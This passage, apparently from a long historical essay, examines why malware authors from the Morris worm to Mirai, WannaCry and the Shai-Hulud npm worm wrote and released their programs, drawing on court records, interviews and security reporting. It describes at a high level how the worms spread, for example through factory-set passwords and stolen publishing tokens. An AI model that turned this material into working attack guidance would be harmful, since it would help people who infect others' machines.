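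The student who wrote the Sasser worm told police that he had started with a different worm, Netsky, which was meant to remove two rival worms, Mydoom and Bagle, from infected machines. Some versions of Netsky did remove them, which supports his account. Sasser didn't, but by then he had another reason to continue. He told the magazine *Stern* that he had been the hero of his class as Netsky spread. Police arrested him after acquaintances hoping for a reward from Microsoft named him. A juvenile court accepted that he hadn't acted for money and gave him a 21-month suspended sentence and 30 hours of community service.

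### How the motive behind Mirai changed

Mirai infected routers, security cameras and video recorders, mostly by trying factory-set passwords that owners had never changed. The infected devices formed a botnet for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman wrote the malware. Much of the evidence about them comes from KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the website of journalist Brian Krebs, which Mirai had knocked offline for nearly four days.

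Jha had worked on servers for Minecraft, a game in which players build worlds out of blocks. People often run these servers as businesses. A popular one could earn its owner more than $50,000 a month, but if it went down, its players moved to another. Jha complained online about attacks on his own server, and he and White then founded ProTraf Solutions, which sold protection from such attacks. Robert Coelho, whose company ProxyPipe sold the same service, said that people at ProTraf attacked his customers in 2015 and that many of those customers switched to ProTraf as a result.

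Techdirt's *How Minecraft Led To The Mirai Botnet* quotes FBI agent Bill Walton as saying that the three originally developed Mirai to corner the Minecraft market. They then saw how powerful it was, and it "just became a challenge for them to make it as large as possible". Mirai removed competing malware from the devices it infected, and in July 2016 Jha taunted the owners of rival botnets about this on Hackforums, a forum for mostly young hackers. He wrote in an application to join a group there that he liked to use his programming skills for "personal gain".

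By September Jha was renting out parts of the botnet for $5,000 a week or more. He explained the business to Coelho in an online chat on 28 September, after Coelho had got an internet provider to cut off the server that controlled Mirai. Jha bore no grudge about it. He said that the attacks on ProxyPipe were just business, and that the owners of one large Minecraft server were currently paying him to hit another, Hypixel, for 45 seconds every 20 minutes. Coelho thought the timing was meant to let players get back into a game and then throw them out again, until they were angry enough to leave for a competitor.

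Minecraft was still part of it, but Jha was now selling attacks to other people in the trade. Jha and his co-authors also demanded money from companies to stop attacking them. One hosting provider received a demand for 10 bitcoin, then worth about $5,000. The demand would double if the provider didn't pay within four hours of the attack starting.

Renting out the botnet also loosened their control. Jha said the attack on Krebs's site came from a customer who was upset about the arrest of another hacker, and that it went on for hours while Jha was away. He claimed that he blocked further attacks on the site when he got back, and that he had liked Krebs's article. The story is convenient, but he told it to someone he had just attacked, before anyone had charged him, and he was frank about his victims in the same chat. When Coelho pointed out that the attacks affected people's lives, Jha replied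 that he had "stopped caring about other people a long time ago". He may have been showing off, but this is about as clear a statement of indifference as any of these authors gave.

Jha also attacked his own university, Rutgers, repeatedly between November 2014 and September 2016. In an anonymous interview that Krebs traced to him, the attacker said that a client who hated Rutgers was paying him $500 an hour. Jha later gave investigators a different account, described in the prosecutors' sentencing memo quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2018). He launched the first attack to delay other students' registration for a class he wanted, the second to put off a calculus exam, and the last two partly for the publicity and outrage. This account is probably nearer the truth, because it is embarrassing and specific. But money may also have been a motive, since the attacker had urged Rutgers to buy protection,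 which Jha's company sold.

### Why they published the code

On 30 September 2016, two days after the chat with Coelho, Jha posted Mirai's source code on Hackforums for anyone to use. This seems odd for someone who made his living from a botnet, because the number of badly protected devices was limited. Within days, several new Mirai botnets were competing for them.

In the post, which ITPro's *Mirai* quotes, Jha wrote that he had never planned to stay in the business long, that he had made his money, and that too many people were now paying attention to these devices. He admitted a more pressing reason in his plea agreement. According to eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks*, he posted the code to create "plausible deniability" in case police found it on the authors' computers. A copy on someone's hard drive is strong evidence against him if only the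 authors have the program, but it proves little once thousands of people have downloaded it.

The timing supports the plea agreement's explanation. The FBI had questioned Jha and White some weeks before the post, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), and Jha also erased the virtual machine from which he had run Mirai. The two explanations are compatible, since unwanted attention is a good reason to leave a business. Jha may also have wanted status. Coelho, who had taught him much of his programming, said that Jha liked praise and bragged too much.

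White had published botnet code before, though neither reason he gave was that he wanted it to spread. He had written parts of Qbot, an earlier program of the same kind, and told Krebs that a former friend forced him to post it by threatening to reveal his personal details and send armed police to his home. He also said he released everything because people he had shared it with were secretly reselling it.

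Publishing Mirai spread it further than its creators' own botnet had. On 21 October, somebody used a Mirai botnet to attack Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, which disrupted Twitter, Netflix and Reddit for much of the day. The FBI doesn't believe the three creators were responsible. Another man, Daniel Kaye, used a variant in attacks that failed but still cut off almost a million Deutsche Telekom customers. The creators could shut down their own botnet but had no way to recall the copies that other people ran.

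The Justice Department found that Jha and Norman went on to help infect over 100,000 more devices from December 2016 to February 2017, mainly for advertising fraud. The fraud used the devices to imitate people viewing adverts. This was a less conspicuous way to make money, and it brought in about 200 bitcoin, then worth over $180,000, according to plea agreements reported by KrebsOnSecurity.

In September 2018 a court in Alaska sentenced each of the three to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution. The Justice Department's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime* credits them with substantial help in other investigations. For the attacks on Rutgers, a court in New Jersey also sentenced Jha to six months of home confinement and ordered him to pay $8.6 million in restitution.

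### The six cases compared

| Release | Stated motive | Evidence for or against it | Control kept | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris worm, 1988 | To demonstrate weak security | For: nothing destructive in the code, early attempt to warn. Against: hidden origin, no way to halt it | None | Probation, 400 hours' service, $10,050 fine |
| Melissa, 1999 | None given; said he expected only minor harm | For: one batch of mail per computer. Against: fifty messages in each batch, stolen account | None | 20 months in prison, $5,000 fine |
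| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | First an accident; later, free internet access and curiosity | For the later account: password-stealing tool. Against: overwrote files | Over the password theft, not the spread | No trial, for lack of a law |
| Anna Kournikova, 2001 | To show that people had learned nothing | For: deleted nothing, surrendered quickly. Against: knew about viruses | None | 150 hours' service |
| Sasser, 2004 | To fight other worms, then fame among classmates | For: Netsky removed rivals. Against: Sasser did not | None | 21 months, suspended; 30 hours' service |
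| Mirai, 2016 | Business advantage, then income | For: rentals, extortion, advertising fraud. Also: boasting and grudges | Over their own botnet, not the published code | Probation, 2,500 hours' service, $127,000 restitution; more for Jha |

No single motive fully explains what any of these authors did, except possibly de Wit. Jaschan started out wanting to fight worms and came to enjoy the fame. Jha at various times wanted customers, money, admiration and a postponed exam, and prosecutors quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) said he also attacked people he held grudges against. The later interviews with young hackers showed a similar shift from curiosity to wanting reputation or money.

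Several of these malware writers also said that events had gone further than they expected. Morris misjudged how often his worm would copy itself, and De Guzman misjudged how far his would travel. Jaschan wanted Sasser to spread but seems not to have thought about the damage. Mirai's creators were trying to build the largest botnet they could. Morris's case is the only one with strong evidence of surprise from before he had anyone to persuade, so it is hard to say how common real miscalculation is.

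The claim that some of these programs escaped from a test is even weaker. Morris released his worm deliberately and built it to survive attempts to kill it, although Weaver and colleagues called it an escaped experiment. De Guzman eventually withdrew his suggestion that the release was an accident. If either man was testing his program, he was doing so on other people's computers. An author can use a few of his own machines to check that a worm copies itself, but they won't show him how it behaves on thousands of strangers' machines. For a curious author, finding that out may be most of the attraction.

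The sentences in these cases are a poor guide to how bad the motives were. Smith and the Mirai authors got lighter sentences for helping the FBI, Jaschan was a juvenile when he wrote his worm, and de Guzman never faced trial.

The sample may also over-represent people who wanted attention, because someone who releases a worm for money, tells nobody and never posts about it is much less likely to end up explaining himself in court. Jaschan's acquaintances knew what he had done, and Krebs identified Jha partly because the programming skills he had listed on Hackforums matched those on his public LinkedIn profile.

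## What the records of virus-writing groups show about status

Virus-writing groups often had members in several countries, so those who wanted to impress each other had to do it in writing. They signed their code, argued on bulletin boards (computers users dialled into by modem to swap messages and files) and published electronic magazines. These records show what earned virus writers respect and how much they could earn without infecting anyone's computer.

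### Bulgaria around 1990

Bulgaria produced far more than its share of viruses around 1990. In *The Bulgarian and Soviet Virus Factories*, Vesselin Bontchev, who ran a virus laboratory in Sofia, described the virus writers he knew, using their initials, and blamed conditions in the country. The state had taught large numbers of young people to program but had little work for them, and a programmer there earned about a hundredth as much as an American one. Nearly everyone used pirated software, so viruses travelled on copied disks, and no law forbade spreading them.

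That helps explain why there were so many virus writers, but their own reasons varied. T.P. wrote a virus, then a program to block it, then a virus that got past the program, and carried on until he had about 50 versions. The viruses escaped because he shared his computer and didn't clean up after himself. Two school pupils in Varna released viruses on purpose, collected infected files and used a counter inside each one to plot how the infection had spread. "Lubo" and "Ian" put their real names in the Murphy virus and said they had written it in one night to get back at a boss who hadn't paid them. Bontchev pointed out that revenge didn't explain why there were at least four versions of Murphy.

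The best known of them called himself Dark Avenger. His first virus appeared in spring 1989. It infected a program whenever the user opened or copied it, so an antivirus scanner that didn't recognise the virus would spread it to every program it checked. Every sixteenth time an infected program ran, the virus also overwrote a random part of the disk. By the time the user noticed, the backups were probably damaged too.

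Bontchev reported that Dark Avenger called destroying data "a pleasure". Dark Avenger gave Gordon a milder account in *Inside the mind of Dark Avenger*, a set of conversations from 1992. He said he was sorry about the destructive code and hadn't known what else to put in the virus. He had been most interested in a program that could go where he couldn't, and said the American government could keep him out of the country but not his virus.

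Neither Bontchev's account nor Gordon's is neutral. Dark Avenger had a long feud with Bontchev and had released viruses under Bontchev's name, while Gordon let Dark Avenger remove any answers he didn't like. But even if Dark Avenger didn't know what else to put in his first virus, that doesn't explain the string of later ones Bontchev attributed to him, almost all of which were very destructive.

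A critic in the hacker magazine Phrack called the interviews a scam, which Gordon denied. She had reached her interviewee through an intermediary, and two antivirus researchers, including Bontchev, had identified the interviewee as Dark Avenger. The interviews are probably genuine, though an outsider can't check them.

### How a virus made its author's name

Dark Avenger was open about enjoying the attention. He liked seeing his name in magazines, and he liked "a LOT" seeing his viruses in Western antivirus programs. His career shows how a reputation grew:

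1. The writer shows something new. After his early viruses, Dark Avenger uploaded the Mutation Engine, a module that other people could add to their own viruses to make each copy look different. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reported that he included instructions and a phone number for technical support, which produced no response.
2. Other virus writers give him credit. The magazine of the American group Phalcon/Skism ran a profile, 40Hex's *The Dark Avenger*, that introduced him as Bulgaria's most dangerous virus writer. From that magazine, it was a compliment.
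3. Antivirus firms name the virus and add it to the list their software detects. Dark Avenger said he was "just excited, happy" when he first saw this in McAfee's scanner. He also said that a researcher, evidently Bontchev, had given him his pseudonym. He had put the words "Dark Avenger" in the virus, but he only started using them as a name after the researcher did.
4. The press reports it. Bontchev thought that some people wrote viruses just to see their names, or their viruses' names, in the newspapers.
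5. Imitators follow, hoping for the same. Lubo and Ian built Murphy from parts of Dark Avenger's work, and somebody with Murphy's source code then produced at least five more viruses.

### Which rewards needed a release

A virus writer could get most of this without releasing a virus. Virus eXchange, a bulletin board that a student ran from his home in Sofia, gave anyone who uploaded a new virus access to its whole collection of about 300. W.T., another of Bontchev's subjects, wrote viruses partly to get this access. Other Bulgarians sent their viruses to antivirus researchers. Bontchev said some of them were satisfied once the best antivirus programs detected their virus, and didn't bother to spread it.

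Jenkins writes in *A virus is not always the product of a sick mind* that the greatest honour was for a virus to become so widespread that a company marketed a product to detect it. A virus would have to be released to spread that far, but scanners could list it without a release. Only a small fraction of known viruses ever spread in the wild, so most virus writers whose work was listed probably never caused an outbreak.

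The group 29A built its reputation largely on technical firsts, including the first virus for 64-bit Windows and the first worm to spread from one mobile phone to another (Martin, 2008, *29A folds*). Another programmer can confirm such a first by reading and testing the code, so infecting strangers adds little to the claim. 29A also published seven issues of a magazine with source code and tutorials, according to a report quoted by Darknet. An earlier group, NuKE, used viruses such as NPOX and Vice to mark its territory, as Gordon put it. Other collectors with a copy of the virus would see the group's name in it, whether or not the virus was in the wild.

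Virus writers usually had to release a virus to make front-page news or to enjoy watching it spread. *Notes from the virus Underground* (Neely, 1999) describes RAiD, a member of the group SLAM, who emailed the journalist a copy of his new virus, Toadie, eight hours before he planned to release it. He hoped "the entire world will see it", and within weeks he was asking on a public newsgroup how far it had spread, having heard of four or five infections. RAiD wanted strangers to see his work, but a writer who mainly wanted the admiration of other virus writers had much less reason to release anything.

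Publishing a virus could still cause harm, because readers could release it. Mike Ellison, who wrote for Phalcon/Skism as a teenager under the name Stormbringer, published his source code in 40Hex but kept live copies on his own machine. In 1994 a man on the other side of the world contacted him for help. Somebody had compiled one of Ellison's viruses and loaded it onto the man's computer, where it was filling the hard drive with records of everything he typed. Ellison phoned to help him remove it and left the group the next day.

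### Rules about damage and copying

The groups generally said they were against damage. In early 1992, ten callers who said they belonged to Phalcon/Skism told Computerworld that they wrote viruses for the thrill, the challenge and the status. *Challenge, Notoriety Cited as Impetus for Virus Developers* (Alexander, 1992) quotes the group's founder, Hellraiser, who compared virus writing to graffiti, "getting our name across", and said that damage "happens in the process". Other alleged members later admitted writing viruses that were clearly meant to do damage. The group reprinted the article in 40Hex (1992) with its own comments, one of which corrected the spelling of Hellraiser's name.

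He had reason to care how his pseudonym was spelled. A few years later he was living on unemployment cheques, and according to the magazine article *Viruses Are Good for You*, the pseudonym was the only credential he needed.

Ellison also remembered Phalcon/Skism as firmly against destructive code, with "one or two notable exceptions". By 1999 the CodeBreakers, a group of ten, and their friends had a similar norm. Evul, from an allied group, told Neely that malicious people were "not accepted around us". But the norm covered only a narrow kind of damage. Opic, who edited the CodeBreakers' magazine, didn't write viruses that destroyed data. His best-known virus, Caligula, searched for the private key victims used to read their encrypted email and uploaded it to his site. He said he didn't intend to use the keys.

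RAiD openly ignored the rule. One of his viruses could wipe a hard drive, and when a researcher asked whether he felt any impulse to apologise to a victim, he answered, "None Whatsoever". Opic called him part of a small minority, and Gordon agreed that he was unrepresentative, but he still had a group and people to chat with. Disapproval seems to have been the main penalty, and it had little effect on him because he enjoyed being the villain.

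Virus writers also looked down on copied work. The CodeBreakers said their aim was to find new techniques, and they dismissed Melissa as something Smith had put together from two earlier viruses. They had another reason to disown it, though, because the FBI was asking about one of their former members. Dark Avenger dismissed the members of NuKE and Phalcon/Skism as kids who mostly wanted fame and were mostly poor programmers. Copying was still common. Bontchev counted more than a hundred variants of four viruses whose source code was public, and these made up about 20% of all the viruses then known. By changing a few lines, a beginner got a virus of his own, and perhaps one that antivirus scanners would list by name.

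### How antivirus researchers provoked new viruses

Antivirus researchers controlled one of the main rewards, and some also made the kind of taunts that Gordon had linked to new viruses. Bontchev admitted to causing one virus in much this way, though he hadn't meant to insult anyone. He told a friend, V.B., that infecting EXE files, one of the two main kinds of program file at the time, must be much harder than infecting the other kind. Soon afterwards V.B. brought him a virus that infected only EXE files, then lost interest and never wrote another. Bontchev's account is good evidence because he was blaming himself.

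Dark Avenger's complaint that Bontchev's articles were "a plain challenge to virus writers" is weaker evidence, because it shifted the blame to a man he hated. Dark Avenger said he began his first virus in September 1988 after reading a magazine article about viruses that he called stupid.

Nick FitzGerald of Virus Bulletin later publicly called a virus writer's programming "pathetic". He then became the target of ColdApe, a virus that made infected users, who had no part in the quarrel, unwittingly email him propositions about "hot monkey love". He told Neely that it had taken up hundreds of hours of his and the magazine's time.

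Friendly attention could also motivate virus writers. Before she understood what viruses did, Gordon posted on a message network that she wanted one named after her, hoping Dark Avenger would notice. The demonstration virus that came with the Mutation Engine carried a dedication to her.

### Jobs for worm authors

A job in computer security was a more substantial reward, and in 2004 at least two virus writers got one. Sven Jaschan, who wrote Sasser, was awaiting trial and faced 30 to 40 claims for damages. Virus Bulletin's *Sasser author jobseeking* (2004) reported that he was "desperately" looking for a trainee position so that he could start paying them. Lutz Hausmann, technical director of the German firewall company Securepoint, learned of this from *Stern* and invited him to apply, and Jaschan started on 1 September. Hausmann told The Register (2004) that Jaschan had "some know-how but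 not a high level of skills" and deserved a second chance.

Much of the industry was appalled by the hiring. The antivirus vendor HBEDV ended its partnership with Securepoint, according to iTnews' *Business ties severed over Netsky author*, and Hausmann replied that he didn't care. Graham Cluley of Sophos said the industry mustn't suggest that worms were "a route into employment". Trend Micro objected that rival antivirus firms share samples of malicious code during an outbreak and so need to trust each other's staff, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Security Firm Hires Writer of Worm* (2004). Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thought a blanket ban on such hires was "moronic" and that it was wrong to stigmatise someone for life over something he did as an adolescent. He agreed, though, that the hiring was good publicity for a company nobody had heard of. Mikko Hyppönen (2004), in *Sasser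 author hired by a software company*, was glad that somebody had given Jaschan a chance but said his own firm, F-Secure, wouldn't have.

The other recruit was Marek Strihavka, known as Benny, who had spent five years in 29A. About a year after leaving, he became the main developer of an antivirus program at the Czech company Zoner. *Hacker can't hide from his past* (Lemos, 2005) reports that Czech police then raided his home.

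Raiu (2005), in *The future's bright for (ex-)virus writers*, worried about the example Jaschan set. The hacker Kevin Mitnick had become a popular author and speaker after his conviction, and Raiu expected Jaschan's notoriety to sell books too and make him an idol for bored 12-year-olds. That is possible, but Raiu gave no example of anyone who had started writing worms for the sake of a career. Jaschan's job did depend on an outbreak, but he had to be arrested before he got it, and he seems to have wanted it because he had been caught and needed money. Strihavka's job did not depend on an outbreak. He had made his name in a group known for its technical work, so his case is better evidence that publishing viruses can lead to a job than that releasing them can.

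### Writers who left no record

All this evidence comes from virus writers who liked to talk about their work, or at least to sign it. Gordon told Neely that several hundred virus writers had a presence on the internet, in about fifteen groups that an outsider could find, and that many others never told anyone what they did. Bontchev listed nine Bulgarian viruses whose authors he couldn't identify, and at least one of those viruses was quite sophisticated. An anonymous author may still enjoy reading about his virus in the newspaper, but he can't get much credit from his peers.

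The virus writers who did talk were often performing. *Faces Behind The Masks*, an article based on interviews with virus writers, describes many of them as ordinary people whose lives were far more exciting online than offline. The archives therefore probably make status look more important than it was among virus writers as a whole, and there is no good way to tell by how much.

### Why the scene shrank

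By early 2008, 29A was down to one active member, VirusBuster, who closed it and thanked everyone who had worked to make it "the best one". Members left because they got older, but for years new teenagers had replaced them, and ageing doesn't explain why that stopped.

Police pressure is another possible reason the scene ended, but arrests don't seem enough to explain it. They clearly ended some careers, and EXE-GENCY wrote in *A brief history of UK virus programming* (2000) that every British virus writer so far had either retired or been arrested. In Ukraine, the security service targeted VX Heaven, a large online archive of viruses and magazines, and its founder closed it for good after another raid in 2018. But he said in Red Hot Cyber's *Herm1t Interview* (2024) that the security service first visited him at the end of 2011, well after 29A had folded. The CodeBreakers went back to writing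 viruses within months of the FBI shutting down their website.

Boredom may also have led some virus writers to stop. P.D., a Bulgarian who had tried to write the shortest virus in the world, gave up because it was "so easy, that it is not interesting". But people could still be the first to write a virus for a new kind of computer, and the group 29A was doing this as late as 2004.

Money is probably the most convincing explanation. By 2004, Hyppönen was describing Bagle and Mydoom as the work of professionals who cooperated with spammers. A newcomer with a new technique could now sell it or use it, while publishing it in a magazine would only help competitors and antivirus firms. This is an inference from timing, since there is little testimony from people who might have joined a group in 2005 and didn't.

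A few hobbyists carried on. Second Part To Hell was still posting new work in January 2024 on *Second Part to Hell's artworks*, which also has an archive of the old magazines.

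## What the malware itself shows about money, politics and war

Money probably ended the hobbyist groups, but the evidence for that is mostly timing. The malware of the period is a separate source of evidence. Someone who wants to rent out infected machines has to write code that lets him reach them, and someone who wants his worm to stop one day has to write code to stop it. He writes it before anyone asks him to explain himself, so the code shows what he prepared for, though not everything he wanted.

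### From free-spreading worms to botnets and ransomware

The biggest worms of 2001 to 2003 gave their creators almost nothing to sell. The first version of Code Red, in July 2001, had a faulty random number generator, so its copies all attacked the same addresses and infected few machines. A corrected version appeared six days later and aimed a flood of traffic at the White House website.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled its spread with an equation from the study of epidemics:

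da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Here, a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K is the number of others that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. K was about 1.8, so infections at first doubled every 23 minutes. Slammer, in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds and carried no payload. Neither worm had a channel for orders from its author, and both spread so fast that an author could hardly have directed them.

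Sobig, an email worm released in several versions in 2003, was closer to a business. Weaver and colleagues noted that a program associated with it turned infected machines into mail relays for spammers and into web proxies, which made fraudulent sites harder to shut down. Every version after the first also had a date on which it stopped spreading. An expiry date is more useful to someone who tests a product, withdraws it and releases the next one than to a vandal.

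By 2005 a Californian named Jeanson Ancheta was running a business from a botnet. He and a partner earned more than $107,000 from advertising companies by secretly installing the companies' software on over 400,000 machines. He varied the timing and rate of the installations so that network administrators wouldn't notice.

Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand payment for the key, needs even more management. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, didn't copy itself. Its operators sent it by email and through an existing botnet, and kept the keys on their own servers. Ransomware victims paid more than $1 billion in 2023, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis.

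| Program | Machines infected | Control after release | Known income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Red, 2001 | About 360,000 | None | None |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | None | None |
| Ancheta's botnet, 2004–05 | Over 400,000 | Commands sent to each machine | Over $107,000 |
| CryptoLocker, 2013–14 | Over 234,000 | Operators held the keys | About $27 million in its first two months |

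These are famous cases, so they show the direction of the change better than its size. Free-spreading worms also continued to appear. Conficker infected millions of machines from late 2008, and its creators plainly wanted to use those machines.

### Does making money require control?

The usual explanation for the shift is that making money from malware requires control over it, and that fast, uncontrolled spread attracts attention, rivals and police. Parts of this explanation are better supported than others.

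An author who wants to make money from malware needs a way to collect, but he doesn't have to control where it spreads. A spammer has to know where his relays are, and a ransomware operator has to know who has paid. Sobig mailed itself wherever it could, and its relays were still usable. Conficker also spread by itself, but it accepted only updates signed with its authors' cryptographic key, so nobody else could easily take it over.

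Attracting attention does seem to reduce what a worm earns. Conficker was one of the largest worms ever released, and each infected machine checked 250 new domain names a day for instructions. A group of companies and researchers began registering the names before the worm's creators could, and the creators then raised the number to 50,000 a day. In April 2009 some of the machines received spam software and a fake antivirus program, a modest return for a worm of that size.

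Rivals are also a problem. Code Red II, which shared only a name and a target flaw with Code Red, left a backdoor on each machine that anyone with a web browser could use. Nimda used those backdoors to spread the following month. Staniford and colleagues logged the machines that attacked one Californian laboratory and found about 20,000 infected with two of these three worms and 1,000 with all of them. But operators of controlled botnets lose machines to each other too, as Mirai's rivals did to Mirai. Rivalry is a reason to secure a machine after infecting it, and has little to do with how fast a worm spreads.

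The argument about police is the weakest. Nobody has been convicted over Code Red, Slammer or Sobig, although Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for Sobig's author, but Ancheta, who tried to stay unnoticed, got nearly five years in prison.

Criminals may still behave as though attention leads to arrest. *Taxonomies of Cyber Adversaries and Attacks* (Meyers, Powers and Faissol, 2009) describes professional criminals as preferring to avoid attention, but adds that they are one of the groups about which least is known. Some malware code supports this description. The first version of Conficker did not infect machines with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, and many later ransomware programs check for Russian or a neighbouring language and quit if they find it. The most likely reason is that the programmers didn't want victims in their local police's jurisdiction.

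### WannaCry

WannaCry looks like a counterexample, because it spread without any control and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock each machine. It appeared on 12 May 2017, used a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about and kept secret, and shut down computers in British hospitals and many other places.

WannaCry was a commercial failure. Bitdefender put the total at 345 payments, and Fortune (2017) reported that the attackers withdrew about $140,000 that August. If WannaCry infected 200,000 computers, towards the low end of the estimates, the attackers received about one payment for every 580 computers and made an average of roughly 70 cents per computer.

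One reason is that the attackers couldn't match payments to victims. According to SecurityWeek, the program was meant to give each victim a separate bitcoin address, but a bug made it use three shared ones instead. Victims who paid therefore had little chance of getting their files back, and security experts advised against paying. The attackers soon released a version without the bug, which suggests they did want to be paid.

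The attackers seem to have accepted that the malware would spread widely but misjudged what that would do to their income, though they may not have expected an epidemic. Symantec later found nearly identical versions from earlier in 2017, which had spread inside a few organisations using stolen passwords. The main change in May was the addition of code that exploited the Windows flaw and had leaked the month before. The new version also looked for victims at random addresses across the internet, and whoever added that must have expected it to travel. IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'* reports a different view from the security company Recorded Future, which thought the shared payment addresses showed that the attackers were unprepared for an attack on this scale.

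WannaCry also had an off switch that anyone could use. Each copy tried to contact a web address and stopped if it got an answer. The address was unregistered until a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered it on the first day, which halted most of the spread. WannaCry's creators may have meant the check to help it avoid analysis, since some test environments answer every request.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* blames a North Korean team for both the worm and the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The charges in *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018) include conspiracy to commit wire fraud, so prosecutors treated money as at least part of the aim. If they are right about the team, its carefully managed theft earned more than 500 times as much as its worm.

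Another group was using the same Windows flaw at least ten days before WannaCry. They scanned for vulnerable machines from their own servers, installed a cryptocurrency miner called Adylkuzz, and closed the hole so that nobody else could get in. Researchers at Proofpoint noticed Adylkuzz only when they were looking for WannaCry. They traced about $43,000 to three Adylkuzz accounts. WannaCry made more, so staying quiet didn't obviously pay better, but it gave the operators weeks without interference.

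### Worms in software-package registries

Programmers build much of their software from free packages that other people publish in online registries. The largest, npm, serves the language JavaScript. A developer who publishes packages there holds a token, a kind of password that lets a program upload new versions for him. Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025 with a name taken from the sandworms of *Dune*, spread through these tokens:

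1. A developer installs an infected package, and the worm runs on his machine.
2. It searches the machine for npm tokens and other credentials.
3. It copies itself into the 20 most popular packages that a stolen token can reach, and publishes new versions of them.
4. Other developers install those versions.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages within days. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, said that once the first person was compromised "there was no stopping it".

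The worm posted the credentials publicly, in repositories it created on the code-hosting site GitHub, where rival criminals could pick them up too. This is strange for a money-making scheme. A practical explanation is that company networks rarely block GitHub. The attackers were also using a web address to receive stolen data, but it soon stopped working because it got too much traffic.

When a second version spread that November, the attackers used the account name UnknownWonderer1. In *Shai Hulud 2.0*, Eriksen treats the name as support for a theory he had heard from many researchers, that the attackers wanted to send a message about how fragile the software supply chain is. The evidence is thin, because someone who just likes *Dune* might also make a *Dune* reference, and Eriksen allowed that it might be for show.

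The aims became clearer in 2026, when a group called TeamPCP was using the worm. The group sold what it stole, and Dataminr confirmed that it had passed credentials to a ransomware operation, Vect, and an extortion group, LAPSUS$. In Yalon, *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, a member called "T" said that "we are here for money", and as quickly as possible. The group was asking $50,000 for the contents of about 4,000 private GitHub repositories and said its best offer so far was $95,000. T said the group had stopped encrypting files because selling the data paid the same and took less time.

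Two months later KrebsOnSecurity (2026) interviewed the group's self-described spokesperson, apparently the same man. He said he had earned about $20,000 in all and that the hacking had never been about money or fame. He called this kind of hacking "fun" and said no employer would listen to someone without qualifications. Australian police charged two alleged members in August, and Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports that one of the charges is dealing in criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more. The group's sales are better evidence of its motives than either interview, and they suggest that it wanted profit, though probably not only profit. Eriksen thought its motives were a mix of money, disruption, attention and ideology.

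So Shai-Hulud is only partly an exception, because TeamPCP gave up control of how the worm spread but kept control of what it stole. That may be easier with credentials than with ransoms, because a stolen password has value even if the thief never contacts the victim again.

In May 2026 the group gave up more control by publishing the worm's source code. SecurityWeek reported that the message published with it invited more attacks. With the criminal forum BreachForums, TeamPCP also offered $1,000 for the biggest compromise made with the code, and scored entries by how often people downloaded the infected packages. Hive Security notes that the prize is tiny next to what the access could be worth, and thinks the group was performing for an audience. But TeamPCP also said it would buy any useful access the contestants obtained, and would pay "way more" for it. The contest therefore looks like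 a cheap way to hire people. Publishing the code may also have helped to hide the group, much as Jha hoped when he published Mirai, although TeamPCP has not confessed to that motive.

Copies of the worm followed within days. Münch, in *When Worm Source Code Goes Open Source*, describes one person who uploaded a near-exact clone that reported to his own server, and a program that recruited machines into a botnet. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that an old version of the worm turned up in four npm packages that September, after 111 days without a sighting. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes another variant, which appeared in October and deletes the victim's home directory if he cancels his stolen GitHub tokens. Weaver and colleagues had described such a "coercive payload" in 2003, which does no damage unless somebody disturbs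 the worm.

TeamPCP's attacks also drew attention that worked against the group. T said that the attention was "not good" and that it would soon be time to stop. GitHub began delaying automatic updates by three days to give people time to catch infected packages. Police opened their investigation in April 2026, after security companies reported the attacks, and made the arrests four months later. The Australian Federal Police put the worldwide cost of cleaning up in the hundreds of millions of dollars (AFP, 2026). Even if the group earned many times what its spokesperson admitted, its victims lost far more.

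### Worms released for a cause

On 16 October 1989, a worm began to replace the login screens of NASA computers with an anti-nuclear slogan, two days before the space shuttle Atlantis launched the Galileo probe with plutonium on board. The worm was called WANK, for Worms Against Nuclear Killers. Meyers and colleagues list it as an early case of political hacking.

The code fits the slogan fairly well. WANK appeared to delete users' files but didn't. The journalist Suelette Dreyfus reported that it also skipped computers in New Zealand, which had declared itself nuclear-free. Administrators still spent days removing it, and some panicked when their files seemed to disappear. The launch went ahead. Investigators suspected hackers in Melbourne but never identified who wrote WANK, and the slogan is the only explanation its writers left.

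Other malware writers have said they wanted to make computers safer, and people have long argued about whether a virus can be beneficial. Welchia appeared in August 2003, a week after a damaging worm called Blaster, and entered Windows machines through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's repair, restarted the machine and searched for more machines to infect. Its unknown author programmed it to remove itself in 2004 and left a note in the code saying so. In the meantime, its searches clogged networks. The worm disrupted check-in at Air Canada and stopped the US State Department from checking visa applicants against its watch list for several hours.

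Linux.Wifatch, which Symantec described in 2015, infected tens of thousands of home routers and similar devices. It removed other malware, closed the service it had entered through and left a message telling the owner to change the password. Its developers, who called themselves the White Team, published most of the code that October and said they had written it to learn, to understand, for fun and for everyone's security. They signed their commands cryptographically to keep control, but admitted that this was no reason to trust them, since somebody could steal the key or find a bug that let anyone in. Symantec found no malicious use of the network, so the code was consistent with the stated motives, but the owners had no way to know that.

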